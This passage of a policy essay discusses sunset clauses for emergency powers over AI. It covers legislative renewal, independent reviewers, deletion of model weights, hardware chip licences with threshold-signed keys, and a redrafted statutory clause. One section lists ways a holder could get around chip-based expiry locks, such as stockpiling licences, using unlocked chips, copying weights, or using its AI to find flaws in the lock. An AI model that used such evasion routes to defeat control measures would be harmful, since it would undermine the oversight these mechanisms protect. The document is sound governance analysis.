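Giving the renewal decision to someone other than the holder of the power helps only if the holder cannot appoint, dismiss or pay that person. Legislatures fail this test where one party dominates, and courts can fail it too, as they did in El Salvador. Judges are well placed to decide whether the evidence supports a particular order. Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, for example, a court must review each detention without trial within ten days. Whether a country should keep a power at all is a political question, which a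 legislature should answer. In an international AI project, the states that supply chips or money but do not run the project could hold the renewal vote.

Those who vote on renewal need information that the holder of the powers may prefer to withhold. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing side would choose the one it found least objectionable. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary. He notes that Ethiopia's constitution requires a special board to publish, within a month, the names of people arrested under an emergency and to give its opinion on any extension.

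One weakness of Britain's 2011 law on terrorism suspects, which Molloy and colleagues treat as a model, is that the minister who uses the powers also appoints the independent reviewer and receives the report before Parliament sees it. For AI, Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a decision to stop a system. Without that right, a reviewer could only comment on test results that the government or the developer had selected.

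Reviews take time and money, and legislators tire of them. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey which found that 12 American states had abandoned their systematic reviews of expiring agencies, partly because of expense and lobbying, and partly because the reviews closed fewer agencies than hoped. A thorough review of three or four dangerous powers is probably worth more than a routine review of every AI regulation.

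### What happens the day after

When a power expires, its holder can keep most of what it built under that power unless a wind-down clause requires it to delete the data, reassign the staff and give up the equipment. When Britain abolished its identity card scheme in December 2010, the law gave ministers two months to destroy the national register, and officials shredded the hard drives the following February. This shows that a wind-down clause is practicable, but because the new government had campaigned against the scheme, it doesn't show that such a clause would work on a reluctant ministry.

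Model weights would be harder to deal with than a register, because someone could copy them onto a few drives without leaving a trace. Auditors could confirm that the ministry had wiped its known copies, but they couldn't rule out others. It would be safer for inspectors to examine a model on the developer's premises, so that the ministry never holds the weights. Deletion can also destroy evidence of how officials used the power, so a court or an archive should first receive a sealed record.

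If an expiring power must be replaced, the parties do best to agree on the replacement before the power expires. South Africa's president had said the February 2022 extension of the state of disaster would be the last. BusinessTech's *South Africa's state of disaster extended as it passes the two-year mark* cites reports that officials then disagreed about how much authority the health minister should have once it ended. The government extended it again.

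An agreed fallback also changes how people negotiate. Deadlock favoured the United States under Intelsat's interim agreement, but under South Africa's interim constitution it was risky for whoever caused it. William MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project could follow South Africa's example. If members had not agreed on permanent rules after five years, for instance, the American share of the votes could drop automatically from 52% to 40%, so the United States would lose by stalling. But it might also refuse to sign, which is the main reason such clauses are rare.

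### Chips and models that stop working

Every rule so far depends on people to obey the date or enforce it. Some researchers, including groups at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, have explored whether hardware could help enforce the date. An AI chip would contain a secure circuit that counted time or computation. When the chip had used up its allowance, it would stop or slow down until it received a new licence.

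The licence would be a short message signed with a secret key. The chip would check the signature against a matching public key built in by the manufacturer, without needing an internet connection. If an outside body controlled the secret key, the holder's chips would stop on the expiry date unless that body renewed the licence. This is one of the few designs that address a holder who openly ignores the law, because it does not require the holder's own staff to refuse orders.

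Parts of the technology are already in common use. Phones check software signatures, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Protecting a chip against an owner who has a laboratory and plenty of time is much harder, and this kind of licensing for AI chips has largely remained a research proposal. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected back doors.

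Whoever holds the key that signs the licence can shut the system down, or threaten to, so no single government should hold it. Engineers can split the key so that a licence needs several signatures. MacAskill would divide his project's model weights in a similar way, with a threshold of two-thirds, or six of the nine founders. If the founders had to sign again every 90 days, any four of them could end the project's use of its models by withholding their signatures.

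A determined holder would have several ways around this:

- It could collect licences in advance, unless each chip accepted only one short period at a time.
- It could use older chips without the lock, or build its own.
- It could copy the model to other hardware. A model cannot expire by itself, so the weights would have to stay encrypted everywhere except inside locked chips.
- It could use its AI to find a flaw in the lock.

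The same lock could also make a transitional authority more powerful. If the authority controlled the licences for everyone else's chips, it could switch off its critics' computers as well as dangerous training runs. It is therefore important that the lock is on the authority's own chips and that others hold the key.

### A clause redrafted

Suppose a bill says: "The minister may order any company to stop training an AI model. This power ends after two years. The government may extend it by order." It looks temporary, but the government can keep the power for as long as it likes. A stronger version might read:

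1. The minister may order a company to stop training an AI model that creates an imminent danger of mass casualties. An order lapses after 60 days. A court may extend it, for up to 60 days at a time, if current evidence shows that the danger continues.
2. This power ends on 1 March 2029.
3. Both chambers may renew the power for one year at a time, voting at least three months before it ends. The first renewal needs a majority of all members, the second 60% and any later one 70%.
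4. One month before each vote, a reviewer nominated by the opposition parties reports on every order. The ministry must give the reviewer all its documents. A late report does not prevent the vote.
5. When the power ends, the minister may issue no new orders. A court may keep existing orders in force for up to six months.
6. No official may use another law to stop training because of the same kind of danger. For two years, any new power of this kind needs the majority that the last renewal failed to reach.
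7. Within 90 days of the end, the ministry deposits a sealed record with the court, deletes its copies of code and weights, and closes its inspectorate. An outside auditor confirms this.

Paragraph 1 limits each order as well as the power itself, so a company that has fixed its model will not have to wait for the minister to change her mind. But judges will have to assess technical and often secret evidence, and they may defer to the ministry. Ackerman would allow emergency powers only after an attack, because security services always report serious threats. That would be too late if the first disaster is the one people most need to prevent.

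The named date in paragraph 2 follows advice from Molloy and colleagues, who criticise a Canadian law that expired on "the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament" after a certain date. The only drawback of a named date is that a delay in passing the bill shortens the term.

Moving renewal from the government to the legislature, in paragraph 3, is the most important change. Voting early leaves three months for negotiation if renewal fails, although legislators will be judging slightly older evidence. The rising majority requirement lets a minority demand unrelated concessions, as when an argument over an intelligence chief helped to block the renewal of Section 702 in June 2026. The requirement stops at 70%, below Ackerman's 80%, because the danger from AI may grow while the power is in force.

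The reviewer in paragraph 4 might leak secrets or campaign against the government. If the vote can go ahead without the report, a hostile reviewer can't end the power by delaying it, but members may vote uninformed.

Paragraph 5 is a savings clause, which keeps orders in force after the powers expire, but with a 60-day limit. A minister could use it to issue a batch of orders on the last day, so a court must approve each order that lasts beyond the 60 days. Paragraph 6 is meant to stop officials from using another law to replace the expired powers or declaring the emergency again. Courts would have to decide why an official had acted, and they might sometimes block a legitimate use of another law. Paragraph 7 would waste expertise, because the ministry would have to hire and train inspectors again if the danger came back.

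A simple majority could still repeal all seven paragraphs unless the constitution protected them. In Britain, where Parliament can change any law by ordinary majority, paragraphs 3 and 6 would be little more than a promise, though a government would have to break it openly, by passing a bill. But constitutional protection would make mistakes in the clause very hard to correct.

### When a needed power lapses

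The stronger clause will sometimes end a power that people still need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power has an even chance of still being needed at each deadline. A simple majority fails to renew a needed power 2% of the time and renews an unneeded one 80% of the time. Under the stronger clause, those figures are 15% and 30%. The stronger clause therefore raises the chance of a harmful lapse by 6.5 percentage points (half of 13) and lowers the chance of a needless renewal by 25 points (half of 50). With these numbers, it is the better rule unless a harmful lapse is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a needless renewal.

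People who fear an AI catastrophe will say that letting a needed power lapse is far more than four times as bad as renewing one needlessly, while those who fear a permanent concentration of power will answer that a needless renewal could also be irreversible. Neither side can settle this with data, and the answer differs between powers. If the minister's power to halt training lapsed, a dangerous run might restart, whereas if a power to inspect laboratories lapsed, the government would mostly lose information.

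Lawmakers can make a lapse less dangerous without making renewal easier. The six months in paragraph 5 keep existing halts in place while the chambers argue. A permanent law could also require developers to keep a model switched off until they had repaired any known dangerous fault, so that they could not restart it just because the minister's power had ended. Courts could enforce this duty on companies without giving the minister any discretion that she might want to keep.
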